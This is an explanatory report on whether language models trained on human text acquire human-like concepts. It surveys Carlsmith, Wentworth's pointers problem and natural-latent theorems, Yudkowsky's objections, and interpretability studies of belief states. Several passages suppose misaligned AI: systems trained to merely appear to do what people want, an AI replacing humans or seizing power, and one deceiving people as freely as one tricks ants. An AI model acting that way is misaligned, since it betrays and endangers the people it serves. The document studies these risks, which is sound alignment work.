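# Whether training on human language gives AI models a human-like ontology

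## What the claim says and why it matters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. Some AI safety researchers infer that this teaches the models the categories people think in, including something close to the human concepts of a tree, a promise or a lie. Others reply that a model can use our words without sharing our concepts, and that any similarity may fade as models become more capable than people. The dispute matters because developers want AI systems to have goals such as honesty, and training can hardly give a system that goal if it has no concept of honesty.

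The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the claim in its current form in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025). He points out that the first stage of training uses a vast amount of human writing, so models have to understand very early what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty". He contrasts this with natural selection, which could not have made humans want inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the spread of one's own genes, including through relatives) because until recently no human had the concept. He thinks that learning human concepts early makes them more likely, though not certain, to shape what a model aims at.

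### Ontology, world model and latent variable

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, but in this debate the word means the set of categories and variables that a mind or model uses to describe the world. Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025) illustrates the idea with an experiment by Nava Haghighi, a doctoral student in computer science. She asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree and got a trunk with branches. The roots she had in mind appeared only after she added that everything in the world is connected. A botanist might think first of the minerals that a tree exchanges with fungi, and a computer scientist might think of a branching data structure. People's ontologies differ, so "human-like" covers a range of them.

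A world model is whatever inside a person or system lets it predict what it will observe. Someone who walks around an oak expects to find bark on the far side and expects the leaves to fall in autumn. The eye receives only light, and the person's world model infers the oak from that light. A quantity that a world model infers but never observes directly is called a latent variable. Happiness is another example, since we see a smile and infer that the person is happy. Two world models could predict the same light about equally well but use different latent variables, one with a variable for each tree and the other with a variable for each cell, or for the whole forest. This report is about questions such as whether the second model contains anything that corresponds to "tree".

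### How a language model comes to contain anything

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, the model learns by next-token prediction. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a passage (a "token", meaning a word or part of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece the writer used more probable. In post-training, developers refine the resulting "base model" through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Rewards may be based on human preferences or on whether a mathematical answer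 or piece of code is correct. Human concepts would mostly enter a model during pretraining. Developers try to put those concepts to use in post-training, although a reward for correct code does not depend on whether the model used human concepts to write it.

Nobody writes the concept of a tree into an AI model. Developers specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside such systems). Researchers have to look for the concept afterwards by examining the model's representation of an input, which is the pattern of numerical activity that the input produces. A model consists of layers of artificial neurons, and the activity in one layer is a long list of numbers that marks a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a direction in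 this space that stands for some property of the input. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the point's position along that direction reflects how salient the property is in the input, and the direction has its meaning because training made the model use it in ways that help prediction. This picture of features as directions is widely used but remains a hypothesis. On this picture, a model has a concept of a tree if some direction tracks trees and the model relies on it.

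*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that researchers use "feature" for both a component inside the model and a property of the input. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Using one word for both can mislead, because a researcher can find the vehicle and be wrong about the content. For example, a direction that responds to every tree in a set of photographs might represent trees, outdoor scenes, or whatever people would label a tree.

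### The pointers problem

A match between the two ontologies matters because people value things as their own world models describe them. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), develops this idea in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He considers an idealised person whose world model is a network of interacting variables, X, and whose utility function, u(X), scores each state of those variables. The person chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], as computed with that world model. Nearly all of the variables in X are latent, meaning that the person doesn't observe them directly. The person cares about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the raw signals that reach the eye.

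People care about the actual state of the world, not their own estimate of it. If we want a stranger to be happy, a grimace that we mistake for a smile does not satisfy the wish. But we express the wish in variables from our own world model, and nothing guarantees that another model contains them or that they match anything in the physical world. (A person may value the happiness of ghosts, for example, and what an AI should do about that is a separate problem.) To serve someone, an AI needs to know which functions of which variables, in the environment or in its own world model, correspond to that person's latent variables. It also needs some account of what "correspond" means. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because our latent variables feel from the inside like pointers to real things.

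His main example concerns an AI that tries to find out what someone wants by showing them pictures from various possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In some of those worlds, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little attention. The AI does not yet treat killing as a distinction worth pointing out, so most of its pictures do not show it, and the person ranks most of these worlds as high as the peaceful ones. A few pictures show a mass grave, probably from a news broadcast, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI concludes that the person wants to avoid worlds in which mass graves appear in the news. If it acts on this, it will favour killings that go unreported. The AI has fitted the rankings correctly, but it has learned the person's estimate of how good a world is, along with whatever distorts that estimate, while the person cares about the killing itself.

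The AI could instead describe its possible actions and have people rank them. Wentworth replies that this works only if people can predict the actions' effects, and that an action may not even fit into their world model, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern thinker's. Observing people's behavior isn't enough either, because most of us care about the happiness of people we will never meet or affect, and none of our choices reveals how much.

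This leaves the AI with two poor options. If it adopts the human world model, it also adopts that model's errors and predicts badly. If it keeps a better model of its own, that model may lack the variables that human values depend on, leaving u(X) without inputs. Wentworth considered this problem of pointers, rather than the values themselves, the main conceptual barrier to alignment. The claim about human text is attractive because if a model that learns from our writing ends up with variables that match ours, much of the correspondence is already in place.

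### Wentworth's argument and his odds

The optimistic case predates today's chatbots. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asks whether ordinary progress in machine learning might produce an AI with the right goals without any special method. He first gives a reason for doubt. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a group of people would predict everything they do, so it would contain their values in the same sense that their bodies do. But nobody could give those values to an AI as its goal without first specifying which patterns among the molecules make them up, just as someone would have to specify which patterns in a molecular simulation of a forest are trees. He calls this specification the embedding, and supplying it is what he means by "pointing" to human values.

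Unlike the simulation, neural networks that learn only to predict often turn out to have a simple embedding of "tree", such as one neuron or one direction in their activity, and this happens across quite different designs and datasets. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would form because the world's structure favours it. The concept keeps the information about a tree that matters at a distance and drops the rest, which suits any system that cannot track every molecule. In later work, he tries to make this exact with natural latents, which are latent variables that meet formal conditions guaranteeing translation between world models. His argument does not depend on human text and would also apply to a network that learned from video of forests, whereas Carlsmith's version rests on the fact that people wrote the training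 data.

Wentworth argues that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way that "tree" is, and that having values is a feature of humans roughly as having a branching pattern is a feature of trees. He put the chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of human values at about 70%. Later training on feedback about what people want could then make use of that embedding, because a ready-made model of human values is an easy way to score well. This second step also needs feedback of a particular quality, and he gave it a 10–20% chance if the first step succeeds. He mainly feared that training would shape a system to look as though it did what people want. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

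The numbers are Wentworth's guesses, but they are consistent (70% of 10–20% is 7–14%). He saw most of the difficulty after the first step, since on his figures even someone certain that models contain human values in a simple form would put the odds of success at only 10–20%. He has since narrowed the first step, so the 70% was for a stronger claim than the one he now defends. He now endorses the claim that the inputs to human values, the things that people value, are natural abstractions, and he is agnostic about whether "human values" is one itself.

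### Yudkowsky's denial

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took the opposite view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 33, known as "lethality 33", he wrote that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He had in mind GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and thought its contents were very likely too alien to translate into human thinking even if researchers could read them. He mostly asserts this in item 33. He comes closer to giving a reason in item 32, where he says that words are only a trace of human thought and the processes beneath them appear in no dataset, so a system cannot learn human thinking just by imitating what people write.

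Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), traced most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to whether an AI's ontology would share human concepts. If human concepts had no faithful translation into that ontology, he argued, the AI could not have human values as its goal or reliably follow instructions, which consist of human concepts. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever met its own conception of "human", and it might well replace us with something that takes fewer resources. He would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable in that case, but he put about 10–20% probability on Yudkowsky being basically right about this.

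Yudkowsky's reply beneath the essay was milder than lethality 33. He expected an AI's ontology to overlap noticeably with ours where it merely predicts the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in it. He expected less overlap in concepts that concern action, and least in concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". He thinks human values are largely of this last kind. He added that more of the disagreement was probably about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI in any direction its builders intend, even when the AI's ontology contains an adequate counterpart of what they have in mind. Wentworth largely agreed with him on this point, answering that he does not expect such training to manage this either and that his hopes rest on other ways of setting the goal.

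### Four links

The hopeful claim is really a chain of four, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

For a model to have a concept such as tree or honesty, some feature inside it has to track trees or honesty, and the model has to rely on that feature. Carlsmith notes that interpretability research often finds features that people can recognise, but he warns of selection effects, since researchers are more likely to notice and report features that make sense to them.

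It must also have the same referent, which is the thing in the world that a word or an internal variable picks out. In the example of the unreported killings, the AI had a variable that agreed with the person's rankings on the pictures it had shown, but the variable's referent was news coverage. Agreement on the cases people have checked is therefore weak evidence of a shared referent, and it is weakest where a person cannot see what is going on.

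The likeness must last as the system becomes more capable. Human categories are clearly useful to a model that predicts human writing. It is less clear that a system would keep them once it is rewarded for solving problems that no person has solved, or once it understands a subject better than anyone whose writing it learned from. If natural abstraction fails, Wentworth expects AI ontologies to become steadily more alien as the systems become more powerful.

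Finally, developers must be able to make the concept the system's goal. A system can represent a value without caring about it. A con man needs a good grasp of honesty to know which lies will pass for the truth, and a model that predicts the dialogue of swindlers needs the same grasp. Carlsmith accepts this distinction, although he thinks that understanding a value so early makes training more likely to build on it. He also thinks it quite plausible that the motivations of current systems would look very strange to us if we understood them, which is consistent with his view that their representations are in many ways human-like.

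How closely an AI's concepts must match ours depends on what kind of AI we want to build. Carlsmith grants that an AI pursuing long-term aims with great power would need almost exactly the right values, because small errors grow under extreme optimisation. He thinks an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power could rely on concepts less like ours, provided they lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can build the second kind. His reasons have more to do with how useful power is for almost any goal than with the AI's concepts.

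## Why different learners might form the same concepts

Wentworth's claim that "tree" is a natural abstraction is one case of the natural abstraction hypothesis. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page extends the claim to people's everyday concepts in general.

### What survives at a distance

When balls bounce around a sealed box without losing energy, nobody can know their directions exactly, and each collision magnifies the error. After enough collisions, the starting positions are no help in predicting where any ball is. The number of balls and their total energy stay the same, so an observer can use those to predict the box's later state and has no use for the other details. Much of the physical world works this way. Someone fifty metres from an oak can detect the effects of its height and shade, but not the effect of where one sap molecule is. A squirrel, a forester and a robot with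 a camera have different uses for the oak, but none of them can use the molecule's position, so all three have reason to keep the same summary of the tree.

*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the idea into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that the physical world has such compact summaries, convergence that a wide variety of learners will find them, and human-compatibility that they are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Some of these claims could be true while others are false. The world could be full of compact summaries that no person has noticed, just as no one had noticed radio waves until the nineteenth century, and a learner that found those summaries would be using natural concepts that aren't ours.

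Wentworth adds that natural concepts are roughly discrete. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but he does not expect a continuum of slightly different tree-like concepts. Without something like this, it would be hard to explain how children learn words. *Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, points out that babies pick up a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear it. The paper also counts as evidence of convergence the human-readable structure that researchers find inside neural networks and the similarity between networks trained separately, though the cause of that similarity is disputed. But Wentworth and Lorell argue that such evidence does not guarantee convergence, because two models can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal structures,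 a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which a guarantee exists. It concerns two idealised learners that make the same predictions about two pieces of data, X1 and X2, but may explain them with different latent variables. X1 and X2 could be two photographs of a street, or the gas in two separate regions of a tank. The theorem rests on two conditions:

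- Mediation: anyone who knows the latent variable learns nothing more about X2 from X1. Everything the two pieces have in common runs through the variable.
- Redundancy: the variable can be worked out from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately one. Any sizeable region gives nearly the same reading, and once we know the temperature, knowing how molecules move in one region doesn't help us predict how they move in another. An earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, gives an artificial example. Alice draws green and purple lines on a sheet of paper, copies only the green ones and sends the copy to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. Anyone can see the green lines in either finished picture, and the pictures share nothing else, so only the green lines in Alice's picture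 help predict Bob's.

To see why these conditions help with translation, let A be a variable that one agent uses to separate X1 from X2, and let B be a variable that another agent can recover from either piece. Write H(B|A) for the uncertainty about B, in bits, that remains on average once A is known. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Write I(X1;X2|A) for the number of bits that X1 and X2 still reveal about each other once A is known. The result is that

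H(B|A) ≤ I(X1;X2|A) + H(B|X1) + H(B|X2).

The proof takes three lines. Whatever uncertainty about B remains after learning A, X1 either removes or leaves in place:

H(B|A) = I(B;X1|A) + H(B|A,X1) ≤ I(B;X1|A) + H(B|X1),

because extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average. X1 can tell us no more about B than it tells us about B and X2 together, so

I(B;X1|A) ≤ I(X1;X2|A) + I(B;X1|A,X2) ≤ I(X1;X2|A) + H(B|X2),

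and putting the second line into the first gives the bound. If A separates the data perfectly and B is perfectly recoverable from each piece, all three terms on the right are zero, so A determines B exactly.

Wentworth and Lorell write the same bound as ε_med + 2ε_red. Their ε_med measures how far the data are from being independent given A, which for two pieces of data equals I(X1;X2|A), and ε_red is an upper limit on both H(B|X1) and H(B|X2). They also prove a converse. Suppose an agent's variable must be translatable into any separating variable that another agent might choose. The other agent could choose X1 or X2, since each accounts for everything the two have in common. The first agent's variable must therefore be recoverable from X1 and from X2, which is the redundancy condition. When both agents' variables are separating and redundant, each determines the other.

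The bound is useful for asking whether an AI shares our concepts because it sets different conditions for the AI's variables and the human concept. If the AI's variables account for what the parts of a scene have in common, they determine any human concept that can be recovered from each part. The person and the AI must also agree about X1 and X2, though they may disagree about everything else, so the theorem doesn't apply where the person predicts badly and the AI predicts well.

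### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with each bias equally likely beforehand, so the bias B starts with one bit of uncertainty. X1 and X2 are separate batches of 100 tosses. One batch is almost always enough to identify the bias. Guessing 70% whenever heads are in the majority is wrong for about one batch in 64,000. The remaining uncertainty about the bias, H(B|X1), is about 0.00006 bits when averaged over all possible batches, and H(B|X2) is the same.

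Suppose another agent has never thought about biases and remembers only A, the exact number of heads in the first batch. Once A is known, the order of the tosses in the first batch gives no further information about the second, so I(X1;X2|A) is zero. The bound then guarantees that A determines the bias to within about 0.00013 bits, so this agent effectively has the concept of bias. But someone who knows only the bias still has about 4.2 bits of uncertainty about A, because nothing in the second batch reveals the exact count.

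The guarantee weakens quickly when each piece of data gives little information. With a single toss in place of each batch, H(B|X1) and H(B|X2) are each about 0.88 bits, and the bound of 1.76 is useless because B holds only one bit. A concept also has to mark a real division in the world, so "heads-leaning" is a cleaner concept when all coins are 30% or 70% than when they can have any bias. Wentworth and Lorell work through a coin that could have any bias between 0 and 1, where B is whichever side comes up more often in a batch of 1,000. If the coin is near 50%, the majority may differ from one batch to the next, and the uncertainty is about 0.058 bits even with ten times as many tosses. Their formula gives a bound of about 0.12 bits, while the version above gives 0.058 because B is exactly known from the batch that defines it.

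### Tree, chair, marriage, fair

"Tree" does fairly well on redundancy. A botanist can usually identify a tree from a piece of its bark or from one of its leaves, so the concept is recoverable from separate parts. It does worse on mediation. If a wood holds eight equally common species, and bark or leaves alone identify the species, then someone who knows only that the plant is a tree can still learn three bits about the leaves from the bark. The variable that separates bark from leaves is something finer, such as "oak". By the bound, this does little harm to the hopeful claim. An AI that thinks in species also has "tree", since the species determines whether the plant is a tree. (Whether it would count a convincing fake is a question about what the word refers to.)

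"Chair" is a less clear case. A reader who commented on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, discussed below, doubted that it is natural. Rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats differ greatly in shape, and what unites them is that one person can sit on them. A learner cannot tell from a single leg whether it belongs to a chair or a table. But if X1 is the shape of a piece of furniture and X2 is what people do near it, then "a seat for one" explains much of what the two have in common, and either gives good evidence for it. A learner that had seen furniture but never a person would have little reason to form the category.

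A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* offered "marriage", along with "apple" and "gluon", as a concept that does not depend on the thinker. Another commenter objected that after a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may hold that a couple were never married while their neighbours hold that they were. In terms of the two conditions, the civil register and the parish's records usually agree, so "married" can usually be recovered from either. Where they disagree, there are two variables, one legal and one religious, and "married" could refer to either.

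With "fair" it is hard even to choose X1 and X2. The shares show whether a division is equal, but people may call an equal division unfair if one person did all the work. The best candidates are perhaps the verdicts of two people who watched the same division. "Fair" can be recovered from each verdict only as far as the two people agree, and even once we know the division was fair, their verdicts would still be connected by other things they have in common, such as their politics or upbringing. Neither condition obviously holds, though nobody has ruled out a better choice of data.

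The literature offers little help with words like these. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 essay by someone learning the theory, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for returning to the same few examples (a gas, dogs, teacups, coins, trees) and rarely discussing "friendship" or "goodness", although the debate about AI largely concerns such concepts. The essay proposes testing the mathematics on a standard list of concepts, from the category of balls and a particular ball named Bluey to monogamy and consciousness. In *The Plan*, their update for 2025, Wentworth and Lorell describe getting feedback by checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. This is a sensible way to test abstractability, but it provides little evidence about whether the same mathematics applies to human values, and the examples they work through most carefully are those where success would be least surprising.

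### What the theorem leaves open

In 2023, critics found several gaps in Wentworth's earlier proofs. Some remain, but one has narrowed because the 2025 bound holds for finite data and imperfect variables, whereas the older theorems mostly described an infinite limit.

The theorem assumes that both agents divide the data into the same X1 and X2, and the choice of division can matter. If two particles are always on the same side of a wall, the position of either one reveals the side, so "which side" is redundant. If the same particles are described by their midpoint and the distance between them, the midpoint still reveals the side but the distance does not, so "which side" is no longer redundant. Wentworth replies that physics supplies a preferred division, because influences travel locally, and that it would be strange for an agent to treat a mixture of several distant places as a single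 variable. The critics were not fully persuaded, since physicists routinely describe things by their centre of mass. His reply seems strong enough for trees and gases, because people and robots both encounter the world one place at a time. It helps less with "fair", where the difficulty is to find any good division.

A more serious gap is that the theorem does not account for computational effort. The product of two large primes determines the primes, so the entropy of the primes given the product is zero, but finding them may take longer than anyone can wait. Similarly, H(B|A) could be zero while reading our concept B out of an AI's variable A remained infeasible in practice. Wentworth's hope in *Alignment By Default* depended on a simple embedding, such as one direction in a network's activity, and the theorem does not guarantee one. He accepted this criticism in 2023 and said he was working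 on it. Wentworth and Lorell still state their result purely in terms of information.

The theorem also does not settle which natural latents a learner will pick up. Adragna, a research fellow who studied the theory's background assumptions, points out that any collection of dogs contains an enormous number of candidates, because each subset of the dogs has its own shared properties. Twenty dogs form more than a million subsets, and people have a word for "dog" but none for nearly all the others. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a natural latent is the smallest variable that separates the pieces of data, so a system that has to make predictions with limited memory should tend towards it. It is also the largest variable that each piece reveals, so it should suit a system that cannot rely on any one input. This gives a learner a reason to use natural latents in general but does not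 explain why it would use "dog" rather than some subset.

### Do the learners have to be alike?

Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when two systems end up with the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike. A learner whose camera records only black and white gets no concept of blue from it, and a mind with unlimited memory doesn't need summaries. Goals matter as well. Harwood imagines a game on a board of 36 black or white pixels, where the player can move around and flip the pixels one at a time. One player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another earns points for black pixels in the inner four-by-four square and white ones around the rim. If both have to use short programs, Harwood expects the first to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second to form "inner square" and "rim".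 They would share no concepts, even though they see the same board and have the same limits. If the hypothesis that different learners form the same concepts requires them to have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike.

A defender replied beneath the essay and conceded only that the systems must share an environment. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they acquired both concepts as their abilities grew. On this view, a capable general-purpose system needs nearly all of the natural concepts in its environment, whatever its goals, because efficient, correct reasoning relies on them. A system could do without them by simulating everything in enormous detail or by reasoning incorrectly. Weaker systems would use some subset. The defender said the hypothesis would be refuted if capable systems in the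 same environment failed to converge on the same concepts because their goals or constraints differed.

The pixel game differs somewhat from that result because each pixel starts out black or white at random, so no part of the board gives information about another. That leaves nothing for a natural latent to capture, and the players' goals are the only source of categories. Another commenter suggested having both players act on the same board. Each would then need the other's categories to predict what the other will do, at least if it is capable enough to learn them. This seems closer to the position of an AI among people, whose goals shape much of its environment. But it also changes what makes a concept natural, since "inner square" would be worth learning only because one of the players cares about it.

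The defender's conditions make the hypothesis harder to test, since anyone can explain away a failure to converge by calling the system too weak or too narrow. But if natural concepts are discrete, the hypothesis still predicts something about weak systems, which should use different selections from the same list of concepts rather than concepts that vary smoothly from one system to the next.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

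The theory has made the least progress on the concepts where Yudkowsky expects AI to differ most from us. He calls these concepts reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he suggests that an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness is not in the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. He adds that "easy to understand" may still be general enough to have a translation. He considers both human values and corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it, heavily reflective.

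Another participant gave examples of reflective values. Much of what people want concerns their own experience, such as being happy or free of pain, and people also want some control over their own future. By contrast, a robot that wants as little blue in the universe as possible hardly needs to consider itself. People can share reflective concepts because their brains are built alike. When a friend says a book is hard to read, we know from our own experience what that is like. One commenter asked whether two people would face a smaller version of the same problem, since no two brains are identical. That seems right, and it makes Yudkowsky's objection a matter of degree. An AI that differs from us more than we differ from one another could still be similar enough for some purposes.

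The best reply in that discussion argues that anything that has to predict people, or systems that people strongly affect, must model people's internals, because what they do depends on what happens inside them. Treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to do this, so the replier expects human values to appear in a capable predictor as fairly explicit variables. Values that people profess but don't live by should appear too, because people use them to describe themselves and those descriptions affect what they do. Knowing the correct answer to a calculation helps someone predict the mistakes students will make. In the same way, a clear idea of what people are trying to say helps a system predict those who struggle to say what they value.

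This reply does answer the worry that an AI would have no counterpart of "easy to understand". An AI could learn what people find easy by observing them, much as a biologist can learn what a bat finds easy to hear. The replier claims only this, and sees little reason to expect such concepts to shape the AI's own goals in a way we would like. A concept learned by observation may also have the wrong boundary in cases that people have never had to judge. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggested the case of an ant trap, which makes ants carry home poison as if it were food. Most people would not call the person who set it dishonest, because they do not think of ants as something they communicate with. An AI could predict every human use of the word "honest" and still think of people the way people think of ants, so that it would not count tricking them as dishonest.

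## What next-token prediction rewards a model for representing

A model will learn human concepts from text only if having them helps it during training. In pretraining, that means helping it predict the next token. Training lowers the model's average loss on these predictions. If the model gave probability q to the token that the writer used, its loss on that token is −log₂ q bits. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 6.6 bits for a probability of 1/100.

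### The two parts of the loss

Let C be the text so far, X the next token, and p the true probabilities, meaning how often each token would follow text like C. For any token, −log q equals −log p plus log(p/q). Averaging both sides over all tokens gives

average loss = H(X|C) + D(p‖q).

H(X|C) is the uncertainty about the next token that remains after predicting as well as possible from the text so far. It is a property of the text, so no model can lower it. Training can reduce only D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the model's error and is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones.

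Suppose the model predicts the next token, X, from a summary of the text so far, S, which leaves out some details. The lowest loss it can reach is H(X|S). Adding another variable, Z, to the summary reduces that lowest loss by I(X;Z|S), the information Z gives about X beyond what S gives. Z can be anything the model can work out from the text, whether or not people have a word for it. It could be whether the writer is angry, or the number of characters since the last line break, which helps predict the next break in fixed-width text, though few writers count characters.

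### A distinction worth 0.029 bits

Suppose there are two equally common groups of writers. Wherever a writer has to choose between "sofa" and "couch", members of the first group write "sofa" with probability 0.6 and members of the second with probability 0.4. A model that knows nothing about the groups can only expect each word half the time, so each choice costs it one bit. If it knows the group, the cost is

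−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits,

a saving of 0.029 bits. The saving is the same whether the groups are northerners and southerners or two sets of people whom nobody has ever thought to distinguish.

This saving is tiny for each choice, but it adds up over a large corpus. If the choice comes up once in 10,000 tokens, a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains a billion such choices, and knowing the group every time would save 29 million bits, or about 3.6 megabytes. The model has to learn the distinction only once to save all these bits, and the same distinction may also help it predict thousands of other words.

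The model has to infer which group a writer belongs to from what the writer has already written. Suppose two equally common groups choose "sofa" over a synonym 60% and 40% of the time. After one "sofa", the first group is 60% likely, and the probability of "sofa" next time rises from 0.5 to only 0.52, which reduces the expected loss on that choice by about 0.001 bits. After 100 choices, the writer's majority choice identifies the group about 98% of the time. A predictor that starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule gives the whole text at least half the probability that a predictor that knew the group would give it, so its total loss is at most one bit higher, however long the text is. Over 1,000 choices, knowing the group from the start reduces the loss by about 29 bits on average, so inferring it along the way reduces the loss by at least 28.

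A model doesn't learn every such distinction, partly because its capacity is limited. A variable that saves 0.029 bits once in 10,000 tokens competes for that capacity with others that save far more. The cues may also be rare. If only one text in a thousand is long or revealing enough to identify the writer's group, the total saving falls roughly a thousandfold. A small model should therefore learn the distinctions that greatly improve prediction in many texts, and a larger model can add finer ones.

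### Models that track what they never see

A belief state is a running set of odds on something hidden. In the sofa example, it is one number, the probability that the writer belongs to the first group. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether next-token training produces belief states. They trained small transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) on strings from artificial processes with three to five hidden states and only two or three symbols. Since they had built the processes, they could calculate the ideal belief state after any string. They then looked for a linear map to recover it from the model's internal activity.

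For one process with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when drawn inside a triangle. The researchers found the same fractal in the model's activity. It emerged gradually during training, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which string. As a model's loss approached the lowest that any predictor could reach, the map recovered the beliefs more accurately.

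Another of their processes repeatedly generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. A reader who knows that a new cycle is about to start and a reader who has just seen a cycle's first bit both consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next, but the second reader knows more about the bit after next. If training rewarded only the immediate prediction, a model could treat the two situations alike. But the distances between the model's internal states closely followed the distances between the ideal beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Differences in next-token probabilities alone gave an R² of only 0.31.

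Shai and colleagues explain this by noting that two pasts may imply the same next token but different later ones, so a model that has discarded the difference will predict those later tokens worse. The design of transformers also helps. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that later positions in a text draw on the activity at earlier ones, so training also shapes the earlier computation to be useful later.

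Quine's problem remains, since infinitely many hidden processes can generate exactly the same strings, and prediction does not determine which of them a model's variables will match. Even the linear form results from training and is not necessary, since a hand-built transformer solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) also cites a 2024 warning that models can pass the standard tests for a world model and still track the world incoherently.

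### From toy strings to text

Natural language is far messier than strings of two or three symbols, and nobody knows its hidden variables well enough to calculate ideal beliefs about them. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) avoided this problem by adding a variable of his own to ordinary-looking text. He had Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, write 400,000 short documents while he pushed its activations at each token along one of eight unrelated directions, chosen to be hard for a reader to notice. The directions were arranged in a ring. From one token to the next, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the documents alone.

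The new model learned the planted variable, although no language has a word for it and it was worth only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats per token (0.07 to 0.14 bits). An ideal observer who knew exactly how each direction changed Gemma's probabilities could identify the active direction 76% of the time. A linear readout from the new model's activity identified it 58% of the time, against 12.5% for random guessing. The new model's average activity for the eight directions also contained a ring, and the true order of the directions fitted best out of 2,520 possible orders.

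Some of the 58% comes from the eight directions also occurring in normal writing, since a model trained on documents that Jerpelea had not steered did better than chance too. Another model, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions, did nearly as well as the main one, with an R² of 0.41 against 0.49. Most of the main model's skill therefore came from recognising each direction rather than from knowing the ring. Jerpelea tried only one arrangement, and he did not intervene on the ring to see whether the model's predictions depend on it.

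In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) do present evidence that models use their beliefs. They gave six publicly available language models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes. They had newly designed 30 of the processes, so the models had probably never seen those in training. Linear maps recovered the ideal beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. The models' predictions stayed about as good after two kinds of intervention on the part of the activity that carried the belief, but became much worse when an unrelated belief was put there.

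Training on prediction had apparently given these models a general ability to infer hidden states, which they could apply to a new process while reading. However, the researchers had selected processes that the models predicted well. The study's main model typically predicted about as well as a simple rule that looks only at the last three to five letters, even though its internal activity contained enough information to do better.

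The hidden variables that matter most in real text are often facts about the writer. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled the writers by hand for eight attributes, such as age, income, occupation and place of birth. They asked nine language models to infer these attributes from the comments. The best model's first guess matched the label about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched about 95% of the time. In one example, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction, and GPT-4 infers that the user is in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. The models could still infer some attributes after anonymisation software had removed personal details, because regional slang and other context remained.

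The labels were the researchers' own judgements, so the 85% figure is how often a model agreed with a careful human reader who could also look things up. The study also asked only about attributes that people already have words for. It shows that the models know many human categories that help predict text, but it could not have revealed a category of writer that only the models distinguish.

### Predicting more than the writers knew

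Yudkowsky thinks next-token prediction rewards abilities well beyond human ones. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer can easily pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that has just read 8,633 has to work out that 89 and 97 come next. That is harder, and for large primes it is practically impossible. A reader with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about the factors, so any loss the model incurs on them is error. Training rewards the model for reducing that error, even where no human reader could.

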